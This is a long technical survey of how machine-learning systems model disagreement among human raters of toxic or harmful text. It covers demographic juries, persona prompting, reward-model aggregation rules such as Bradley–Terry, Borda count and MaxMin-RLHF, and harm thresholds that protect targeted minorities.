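Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. On average, the share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jury matters, but this figure doesn't show whether the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels.

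Unlike jurors in court, simulated jurors hear no evidence and never argue with each other. The operator may also be a company that wants a particular verdict. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an operator may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may pick jurors who share the operator's view. Still, the operator has to specify the jury's composition, and if the operator publishes it, outsiders can object.

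### Routing and weighting by demographics

DEM-MoE, short for "demographic-aware mixture of experts", changes the structure of the network itself. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, worried that a single network would mostly fit the largest groups. DEM-MoE contains many small networks called experts, as many as there are demographic groups. The input x joins lists of numbers for the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. A gate scores the experts and uses only the best two or three:

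p = softmax(Wx + b)

h = Σ pⱼ fⱼ(x), over the chosen experts j

W and b are the gate's learned weights, fⱼ(x) is expert j's output, and a final layer turns h into that rater's predicted rating. The training loss combines the prediction error with penalties for unused experts and for experts that are too similar. Any expert that specialises in a group such as Black women or people over 60 does so because this reduces the loss, not because it was assigned to that group.

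Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with jury learning and four other models on five datasets. DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, and it also did well on offensive comments and doctor-patient conversations. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on the smaller set of DICES chatbot conversations, where demographics predicted little. DEM-MoE's extra structure therefore helps only when the groups rate differently and each has supplied enough ratings.

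*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, April 2026) introduced DiADEM, a model that predicts a rater's label from the text and the rater's demographic characteristics. It learns how much weight to give each characteristic, scales the characteristics by those weights, and combines the result with the text. Its loss includes a penalty for predicting the wrong amount of disagreement about a text. If ten of twenty raters object to a comment, the variance of their answers is 0.25, and if only two object, it is 0.09. A model that predicts the same answer for every rater is penalized in both cases because its predictions have zero variance.

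On DICES, DiADEM's predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the actual disagreement, so it accounted for about 56% of the variation in disagreement between conversations. DiADEM gave race and age the largest weights on both DICES and a second dataset about political offence. These weights are relative, so race can be the most useful of several characteristics even if all of them together do little to predict one person's answer. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), an earlier competition entry by the same group, found that combining characteristics generally helped, but a single one sometimes worked best.

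Both designs need a profile of each rater. In November 2026, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease proposed a design that needs only the rater's group membership (*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*). It models disagreement within groups as well as between them, and it improved predictions of how groups rate toxic text. A developer could use it without storing a detailed profile of every rater, but would still have to choose the groups.

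### Group patterns or individual fingerprints

A model that predicts ratings better when given raters' demographics may have learned how groups judge texts, or it may be using the demographics to identify individual raters. If only one person in the dataset is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can link that description to her personal habits without learning how other Hispanic women judge texts.

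Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) tested the two explanations using about 148,000 labels from 2,614 raters on five tasks, including offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each rater's labels from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary number identifying the rater. When the model predicted how raters it had trained on would label new texts, demographics helped, but the identifying number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number gave no further improvement. For raters the model had not trained on, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

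They then compared raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters whose combination was common. The large gains came from the unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the common ones, so demographics had mostly served to identify individual raters. The raters were all American and the profiles had only four characteristics, so the result doesn't rule out group patterns that depend on other traits, such as immigration status.

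This affects how the earlier results should be interpreted. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, fewer than 9% of the profiles belonged to more than one rater, and they held out texts for testing but not raters. Some of their improvement could therefore come from recognising individuals, although adding rater ID numbers made their model worse. For DEM-MoE, 85% to 92% of the test raters in four datasets also appeared in training. Only 40% did in the toxicity data, so DEM-MoE's success there is better evidence of real group patterns.

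Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, shuffled the demographics in hate speech data so that they no longer matched the raters. The model's performance fell, so it had been using a real link between profiles and labels. But shuffling can also stop a model from using profiles to identify individual raters, unless each rater keeps the same wrong profile throughout. This result alone therefore can't show whether the model learned about demographic groups or individual raters. They also found that demographics helped more when the test data contained profiles the model had seen in training, and when people disagreed about the test texts.

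### Asking a model to play a rater

In persona prompting, the developer skips training and tells a language model to judge a comment as a particular person would, such as a 30-year-old Latina with a degree. This is cheap and needs no raters from the group, so it is most attractive for the groups on which developers have the least data. That lack of data also makes the model's answers hard to check.

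Xu and colleagues tested such predictions from four open models against a baseline that always predicts the dataset's average rating. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an error of 0.78 points on offensive comments, against 0.82 for the baseline, and 0.93 on toxic comments, against 1.05. It also clearly beat the baseline on chatbot safety. On politeness and doctor–patient conversations, none of the four models beat the baseline.

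Xu and colleagues also added these invented ratings to DEM-MoE's training data, which helped on offensiveness and safety but not on the doctor–patient conversations. Randomly chosen personas helped more than ones picked to represent different clusters of raters, so the benefit may not have come from accurate knowledge of particular groups. They advise developers to label such data clearly and never to use it in place of diverse human judgments.

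*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding more attributes to a persona prompt can lower a model's agreement with human raters. Xu and Jurgens found that the results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, and can amplify stereotypes. Orlikowski and colleagues caution against using current language models to imitate how members of a social group perceive a text, particularly without examples of those people's actual ratings. Their fine-tuned models learned little about groups from tens of thousands of real labels, so a one-sentence persona probably would not do much better.

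### What PluriHarms found

Even real ratings may depend less on the rater's demographics than on the text. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured both. A language model wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark, ranging from completely benign to clearly harmful. An algorithm then chose 150 of these versions, mostly from the disputed middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. They also answered questions about their demographics, values, empathy and experience of toxic content.

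Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. People gave higher ratings to prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the effect of one trait to depend on another. For example, political differences were larger among raters with more experience of online toxicity. Raters with more of that experience also gave higher ratings overall, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

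The two figures for traits may be too high. The models that produced them adjusted for each prompt but not for each rater, so a few unusually strict people could have inflated them. The model with interactions also used 24 predictors for only 100 people, so it could have fitted some quirks of individual raters.

People with the same traits can still judge differently, so a small effect of traits doesn't mean that people judge alike. To test whether a model could predict such differences, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. For comparison, they gave it the average ratings of the same 100 prompts. They also tried a written summary of the person's values, and adjusted a specialised safety model, SafetyAnalyst. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

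| Method | Fitted to each person | Fitted to the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with 100 example ratings | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 with a written summary of values | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.311 | 0.361 |

GPT-4.1's typical error in predicting a person's harm ratings was 26.3 points out of 100 without examples, about 25 with average ratings as examples, and about 20 with that person's own ratings. GPT-5, a later model, did no better with personal examples (19.5). WildGuard, a guardrail model, had an error of 40.3 when it answered only yes or no, which was slightly worse than random guessing (38.6). A yes-or-no answer counts as 0 or 100, far from most people's rating of a borderline prompt.

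Some of the accuracy gained by modeling individuals may reflect differences in how they use the rating scale. One rater's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which adding a fixed offset for each rater made a toxicity model far more accurate at predicting individuals' ratings. People also don't always agree with themselves, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

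A person's past ratings were thus a better guide to their judgments than the average. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 with a demographic profile in place of past ratings, but demographic traits explain so little of the variance that a profile could not have reduced the error much.

### From one person to a group

Demographics could still help predict a group's average judgment, because individual quirks partly cancel out. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this by prompting nine language models with texts from three datasets of offensive or unsafe language. The models received the text alone, the text with a rater's demographics, or the text and demographics with an instruction to reason about how the text might affect such a person. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on offensive texts and on inoffensive ones. Guessing would score 50%.

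| Judgment to predict | Text only | With demographics | With reasoning about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| One group's | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| All raters' | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

The gains were clearer when the models predicted the share of a group that would object. Adding demographics reduced the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230. But always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.25, so the text-only models did worse than this constant guess, and the models given demographics were only slightly below that limit. Fine-tuned models had lower errors, 0.198 without demographics and 0.179 with them. Some of the remaining error is noise in the data, because a group may have only a few raters for a given text.

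These gains may not have required much knowledge of the groups. Given only the text, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of raters would object, but this was true of only 17%. When the models reasoned about a particular rater's demographics, that 37% fell to 26%. Describing a specific person seems to make a model predict more disagreement in general, which improves its predictions for every group.

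Wang and colleagues also looked for texts that a group judged more strictly or more leniently than it usually did, and checked whether the models predicted the right direction. Even with reasoning, the best version was less than four percentage points better than chance. This prediction matters most for the immigration comment, because information that immigrants are slightly stricter than average does little to improve a filter that can't predict which comments they are stricter about.

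### The stereotyping objection

Predicting a person's judgment from race or gender treats that person as an example of a group. Critics of the reasonable woman standard objected to the same kind of generalisation, which the model applies automatically to every text. A moderator who reads that "Black users find this acceptable" may mistake a model's guess for something Black users said. Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals partly to avoid presenting a group as having one opinion, but an operator who looks only at the jury's verdict will still miss the dissent. Xu and colleagues similarly note that the experts in DEM-MoE could represent an identity as if it fixed a person's views.

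The reply is that a pooled prediction also attributes a view to immigrants, and it may be further from what they think. Suppose 75% of immigrants object to a comment, but the pooled share is 35%. A filter that uses the pooled share will predict "doesn't object" for every immigrant and be wrong for three in four, while a filter that uses the group's share will predict "objects" and be wrong for one in four.

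This reply is convincing only when the gap between the groups is large. If 56.5% of one group and 43.5% of another object to a text, predicting each group's majority view is right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for giving everyone the same answer. That 6.5-point gain may not justify collecting people's race or religion. The model also has to predict the gap correctly, and Wang and colleagues' results give little reason to trust its prediction for a particular text unless members of the group have rated similar texts.

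A developer doesn't have to choose one figure or the other. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use partial pooling, which lets a group's estimate differ from the overall one only as far as the data support. A simple version is

estimate = w × group share + (1 − w) × pooled share, with w = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of raters from the group, and k is larger when groups usually differ little. Suppose k is 8. With four immigrants, w is one third and the estimate for the immigration comment is 48%. With 40 immigrants who objected at the same rate, and the same pooled share, it would be 68%. The formula keeps a few people from speaking for everyone in their group, but also pulls a small group towards the majority until the developer recruits more of its members.

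### Whose filter it is

A personalised standard suits a filter that a person sets up for their own feed, because they see the result and can correct it if it hides too much or too little. PluriHarms suggests that such a filter should learn from the user's own ratings, which also avoids guessing the user's race or sexuality. Few users will rate 100 texts before they start, so the filter could begin with the pooled estimate, or a group's estimate if the user chooses to join one, and give the user's own ratings more weight as they accumulate.

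The same method gives the wrong answer when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message mocking a colleague's accent. A model fitted to the user's past ratings may correctly predict that the user finds this harmless. If the chatbot then followed the user's standard, the people most tolerant of abuse would get the most help producing it. For a similar reason, the judges in *Ellison* refused to assess Sterling Gray's letters from his point of view. The colleague's view is the relevant one here. A prediction of how people with that accent would react at least concerns the right people, but it is too uncertain to settle a close case without human review.

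Many prompts in PluriHarms concern harm to people other than the user, such as children or victims of crime. Personalisation also improved predictions of how raters judged these prompts, but this doesn't mean a chatbot should apply each user's standard to them. Even when only the user is at risk, as with some requests about self-harm, a user who rates the request as harmless may be the one who most needs protection.

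A personal filter hides a comment from only one reader, so a site still needs a common rule for whether "They should go back where they came from" stays up in a public thread. Predictions of how particular groups would judge comments can help its moderators find ones like this, provided the site also asks some immigrants whether the predictions are right.

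## Combining preferences in reward models

A developer who trains one chatbot for everybody needs a rule for what it should write, but developers seldom write that rule out in full. Instead, they ask raters which of two responses is better and train a reward model on the answers. If the raters disagree about harm, the training procedure combines their conflicting judgments, often without the developer having chosen a rule for doing so.

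### How choices become a reward

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a funny speech for an office party. Response A gets its laughs by mocking immigrants' accents, while response B makes fun of the coffee machine. The reward model gives the responses scores, r_A and r_B. Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses A:

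P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For every choice in the preference dataset, training adds a penalty of

loss = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

which is close to zero when the chosen response already has a much higher score. The fitted model can then score responses that no rater has seen.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe, a response's new probability is proportional to

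original probability × e^(β × reward)

where a larger β means that the developer pushes harder for reward.

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only by chance. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups want different things, the best-fitting reward reproduces the average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the data. Pooling raters is therefore a way of aggregating group preferences, with weights set by whoever recruits the raters.

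### A slight preference against a serious injury

Suppose 80% of the raters find A slightly funnier and gain 1 unit of welfare each if the chatbot writes A rather than B. The other 20% are immigrants, who lose 10 each. If all of them choose the response that is better for them, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and the loss is smallest when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

But the average change in welfare from writing A is

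0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

The reward model favours A, although B would be better for the raters on average. Collecting more choices in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise. The result would be the same if the immigrants lost 0.1 each or 1,000 each, because a choice shows which option a rater prefers but not how strongly.

Real raters are less consistent. If each followed the Bradley–Terry formula with their own gains and losses, the majority would choose A 73% of the time and the immigrants almost never would. A would then win 58% of the comparisons. Its lead in reward would shrink to 0.34, but A would still be ahead.

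Training the chatbot can magnify this lead. If the original chatbot was equally likely to write either speech, the trained one will write A 80% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 3. Some developers magnify the lead earlier, by replacing the raters' choices with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have done this. Every record would then show A as the preferred speech, and the loss would keep falling as A's lead grew, so the data would not limit that lead.

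The reward depends on who is on the panel. With equal numbers of immigrants and other raters, A's lead would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and with more immigrants B would get the higher reward. But the same panel may also judge speeches that mock nurses or Texans, so no single mix of raters suits every prompt.

### Asking for more than a choice

Better statistics alone can't recover how strongly raters prefer a response. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can choose between responses in the same proportions even though a response raises average welfare in one and lowers it in the other. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that a choice omits the rater's reasons and doesn't separate personal taste from a view of the public good. Someone may laugh at speech A in private and still think a company's chatbot shouldn't write it.

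Asking raters to score each speech helps. Suppose the majority gives A 4 out of 5 and B 3, while the immigrants give A 1 and B 5. Both speeches then average 3.4, so A loses its lead, but B doesn't win because raters can't show on a five-point scale that the immigrants' loss is ten times the majority's gain.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested such choices with real raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They then tuned seven small and medium-sized models on the ratings with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The table shows how much each method reduced the models' toxicity scores.

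| How the ratings were used | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating, five-point scale | 0.229 |
| Majority rating, five-point scale | 0.158 |
| Only responses with full agreement, five-point scale | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. It also gave the models more training examples, but averaging the ratings into one per response did nearly as well, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole gap. The amount of data may explain why requiring full agreement did poorly. Raters differed by at least one point on about 85% of responses, so this method discarded most of the data.

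Whose ratings the models learned from affected toxicity less than how those ratings were combined. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's, while the gap between models tuned on every rating and models tuned on the majority rating was 0.084. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. These scores reflect its standard of toxicity, which may differ from that of the women or men who supplied the ratings.

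### Reward learning as a Borda count

The usual way of training a reward model combines raters' preferences according to a voting rule called Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave a poorer student unable to afford college.

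With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With only two responses, this ranking matches a majority vote, but adding a third can change which of the two ranks higher.

Suppose speech C makes fun of the boss. The majority ranks the speeches A, C, B, and the immigrants rank them C, B, A.

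| Speech | Borda count with 20% immigrants | Borda count with 40% immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| A, mocks accents | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B, mocks the coffee machine | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C, mocks the boss | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When immigrants make up 40% of the raters, C wins because nobody ranks it last, even though 60% of raters prefer A to C. The Borda count therefore favours compromises and can protect a large minority. In this example, it protects a minority only if that group exceeds one third of the raters, so it wouldn't protect a group that makes up one fifth.

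The result also depends on which responses the developer includes in the comparison. If the developer added three rewordings of B, everyone would prefer C to all four versions. C's count would rise from 0.60 to 0.84 and overtake A's, even with 20% immigrants and no change in any rater's preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that reward learning has this weakness and that giving less weight to near-duplicates can correct it. They also describe a proof that a simple reward model that scores all responses with one set of parameters can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

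Ignoring how strongly people prefer a response is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every response, the fitted reward ranks responses by average welfare. Mockery of immigrants breaks that condition, because a response that mocks them affects them far more than the alternative does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against just following the strongest feelings, since catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

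Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version, each spread has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. A wide spread tells the developer that people probably disagree about the response. The developer can then inspect it, or score it by the low end of its spread rather than the middle. But an 80% vote for A fits a gap of 0.84 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a gap of 8.4 with one of 10. The model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other responses, and even then it can't reliably measure how badly the immigrants are hurt.

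### Helpfulness and harm on one scale

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their remedy on a different conflict. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, raters compared half of the response pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the models preferred the harmful response.

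| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, middle of the predicted spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the predicted spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, while instructions for a crime may be very helpful to the person who asked. If a single score combines both qualities, enough helpfulness can outweigh the harm. The improvement came from scoring responses cautiously, not from predicting a spread of scores alone. The harmlessness model was much safer still, but it recognised helpful responses no better than chance.

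A developer who knows which question each rater answered can avoid the problem by training two models, one for each question, and deciding openly how to combine their scores. Separate scores also let the developer put each question to different people. The user is a good judge of whether a speech is funny, but the developer could ask immigrants whether it is harmful, since the harm falls on those in the audience.

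### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed giving each group its own reward model and training the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest reward:

choose the chatbot that maximises the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, r_G

Here r₁ to r_G are the average rewards of the G groups, and training also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method assigns each rater to whichever reward model best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. For the office speech, the method would choose B over A because A leaves the immigrants at −10.

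In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters, with prompts that gave each group its own preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. This fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

They then compared trained chatbots with the original one on three pairs of groups. With a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one, chatbots trained on a single reward won 54–56% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences but only 45–46% judged by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 55–58% by the majority's preferences and 56–60% by the minority's. Its win rate for the majority was never more than about one percentage point below that of any single-reward chatbot.

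This suggests that fairness involves almost no trade-off, but each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. The groups' preferences may also have been easy to combine. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But a speech that depends on mocking immigrants can't satisfy both the people who want it and the people who object to the mockery.

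The rule can also be too protective. It would choose B even if A gave everyone else a gain of 10 and the immigrants a loss of 0.1. Identifying the worst-off group is also hard, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves the fit unchanged but could make another group look worst off. The developer needs to set a common zero, for instance by scoring the original chatbot's typical response as zero for every group.

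Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data. The minority's own reward model was inaccurate because a small group provides few choices to learn from. Their alternative learns the features of a good response from everybody's data, and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group.

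In a new film-review test, a minority with 1% of the data scored 0.687 under the shared method and 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 0.808 for a chatbot trained with perfect knowledge of both groups' tastes. On arithmetic problems, where the minority wanted longer explanations, the shared method helped minorities of 10% or less. It lowered the score from 0.317 to 0.277 for a 15% minority and from 0.296 to 0.270 for a 20% minority. Borrowing from the majority therefore helps a group with very little data but can distort the view of a group with enough data of its own.

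*MixDPO* (2026) models how strong preferences are, so that many weak ones don't automatically outweigh a few strong ones. On real ratings, it served subgroups defined by age, gender, education and employment better while staying competitive overall. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) removes the pairs on which a country agrees with a global model, then trains a reward model for that country's viewpoint. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a limited budget for human feedback among types of people before any training, according to stated priorities.

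Most evidence on how averaging preferences affects minorities still comes from artificial setups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) again found that averaging underserves them, but it used controlled data and changed only the reward-learning stage.

### Other voting rules

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, when raters disagree. The theory offers many alternatives to the Borda count, but changing the voting rule doesn't necessarily help a small target group.

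One alternative, Nash learning, looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. This is useful when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because no single response beats both of the others. For speeches A and B, it would choose A every time.

Halpern and colleagues measure rules for combining preferences by their distortion, which is the best possible average welfare divided by the average welfare the rule produces in the worst case. The bounds depend on η, which measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in welfare. For large η, the distortion of standard reward learning is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². The distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no rule can do better with one anonymous choice per rater. A developer needs more information to improve on that limit. Under some conditions, two choices per rater are enough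 to learn how preferences vary across the population.

A developer could also keep several reward models and switch between them. If the models were split in the same proportions as the raters and the chatbot picked one at random for each request, it would mock immigrants in four speeches out of five. This variety suits creative writing better than decisions about harm.

The developer can also give each group a fixed weight, an approach that *MPO* (2025) relates mathematically to MaxMin-RLHF. If the developer knows that A harms each immigrant by 10 units and benefits everyone else by 1, B wins whenever the immigrants' weight exceeds one eleventh, which is less than their share of the raters. If the developer knows only which speech each group prefers, and counts each preference as 1, B wins only if the immigrants have more than half the weight.

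Both kinds of weighting require the developer to know who chose what. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that preference data often lack this information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that some links between these methods and social choice are not yet settled practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that, as of June 2026, developers had not applied pluralistic or social-choice methods to widely available models.

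### What preference datasets record about raters

In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a preference dataset that links choices to individual raters and their backgrounds. A group based mainly at Meta followed it with a larger dataset, Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares Community Alignment with PRISM and HH-RLHF.

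| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separate record for each rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
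| Written feedback | None | On the conversation | On individual choices |

PRISM can show that immigrants and other raters tend to choose differently, if it records which raters are immigrants. But it has only one rater per prompt, so it can't show whether they disagree about the same pair of speeches. Community Alignment can show this for some prompts, though a panel of ten may include few or no immigrants.

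Raters also explained 44% of their choices in Community Alignment, so a developer could learn that someone rejected speech A because it mocked her accent, not because it was too long.

Detailed records don't help if the raters never see the response they want. In the office speech example, if both candidate responses mocked immigrants, the immigrants' choices would show only which one they minded less. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values, and compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote by default. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences and leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary responses included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values",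 the figure rose to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method.

Ali and colleagues collected a smaller dataset, with 27,375 ratings, but it is newer and more useful for studying harm. People rated each response separately for toxicity, bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, and reported their gender, age, ethnicity and politics. They also rated 20.8% of the responses they considered emotionally aware as toxic. A dataset that records only which response someone preferred would not show such mixed judgments.

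### Preferences from a model

A developer can also have a language model choose between responses. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model compares two responses against written principles, and its choices become training data for harmlessness. If a principle favours the response that is less demeaning to the people it describes, the model will probably choose speech B, even if 99% of human raters would choose A.

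Halpern and colleagues point out that writing a constitution still means combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone has to use discretion when principles conflict. If the public votes on the principles, the 80% could reject one against mocking accents.

The model may not interpret the principles neutrally. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, educated and Western people. That study looked at opinions on social questions rather than judgments about harm, but Davani and colleagues found a similar bias in a popular toxicity model, which agreed more with people from some regions and with some moral values than with others.

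Using a model as the labeller also removes the evidence that people disagree. Twenty human raters might split sixteen to four over the speeches, but a model will usually give one answer, and asking it twenty times measures only how much its own answers vary.

### A harm limit set by the target group

Instead of averaging harm with helpfulness, a developer can treat it as a limit:

choose the response with the highest helpfulness, provided that h_T ≤ τ

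Here h_T is the harm that members of the target group would see in the response, and τ is the threshold. If speech A has a harm of 10 and the other two have none, any threshold below 10 rules A out, however many other raters there are. Those raters still influence the choice between B and C, and since everyone prefers C, the chatbot mocks the boss. The majority loses only the difference between A and C, which is less than the 1 unit it would lose with B.

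The developer can't set this threshold from pairwise choices. A member of the target group who picks B over A has said which is less harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, a score of 3 could belong to a harmless speech or a cruel one. The developer also needs harm labels, such as the target group's answers to "Should a chatbot write this at all?" The threshold should apply to each response, because a limit of 1 on *average* harm would allow the chatbot to write A one time in ten.

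Under the limit, immigrants no longer have to outvote anyone, but a harm model trained on labels from only a few of them may be wrong, and its mistakes now block or permit responses outright. The developer also has to identify which group each response targets, even when it mentions several. If τ is close to zero, a model that slightly overestimates harm could stop the chatbot from discussing immigration at all.

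For many requests, changing whose judgment sets the limit would make little difference, since the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected depended more on the prompt than on the rater. Few groups, for example, would accept instructions for hurting a child. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, argues for a fixed minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. Such a standard would work for those instructions, but it would have to be very detailed to determine which jokes about accents are acceptable. Immigrants may accept such a joke from one another but not from a boss, as with reclaimed slurs, so the harm model needs information about who will be speaking.

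## Testing a model against more than one point of view

A harm limit based on immigrants' judgments protects them only if the harm model predicts those judgments well. A developer can't check this with a test set that keeps only the majority label for each text. If a filter leaves up "They should go back where they came from", the decision counts as correct on such a test, even though seven of the twenty raters, including three of the four immigrants, called the comment harmful.

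### What a high score hides

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures how far ordinary scores overstate a classifier's performance by comparing each decision with every rater's opinion instead of one combined label. People sometimes change their answer when they see the same text again, so the paper first had to separate opinions from slips.

They call the answer a rater would give most often, if asked repeatedly, the rater's primary label. Let *f* be the chance that any one answer differs from it. On a yes-or-no question, a rater's two answers to the same text differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

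share of repeat answers that differ = 2f(1 − f)

In the Jigsaw toxicity data, some raters had judged the same comment twice. For comments that about 60% of raters called toxic, 29.1% of repeat answers differed, which makes *f* about 0.176. The share of raters whose primary label is "toxic" is then

(0.60 − f) / (1 − 2f) = 0.424 / 0.648 ≈ 0.65

Removing the slips enlarges the majority a little, but about a third of the raters still disagree with it.

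The table compares scores before and after this correction. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The "perfect" classifiers are hypothetical and always give the majority answer.

| Classifier | Against majority labels | Against primary labels |
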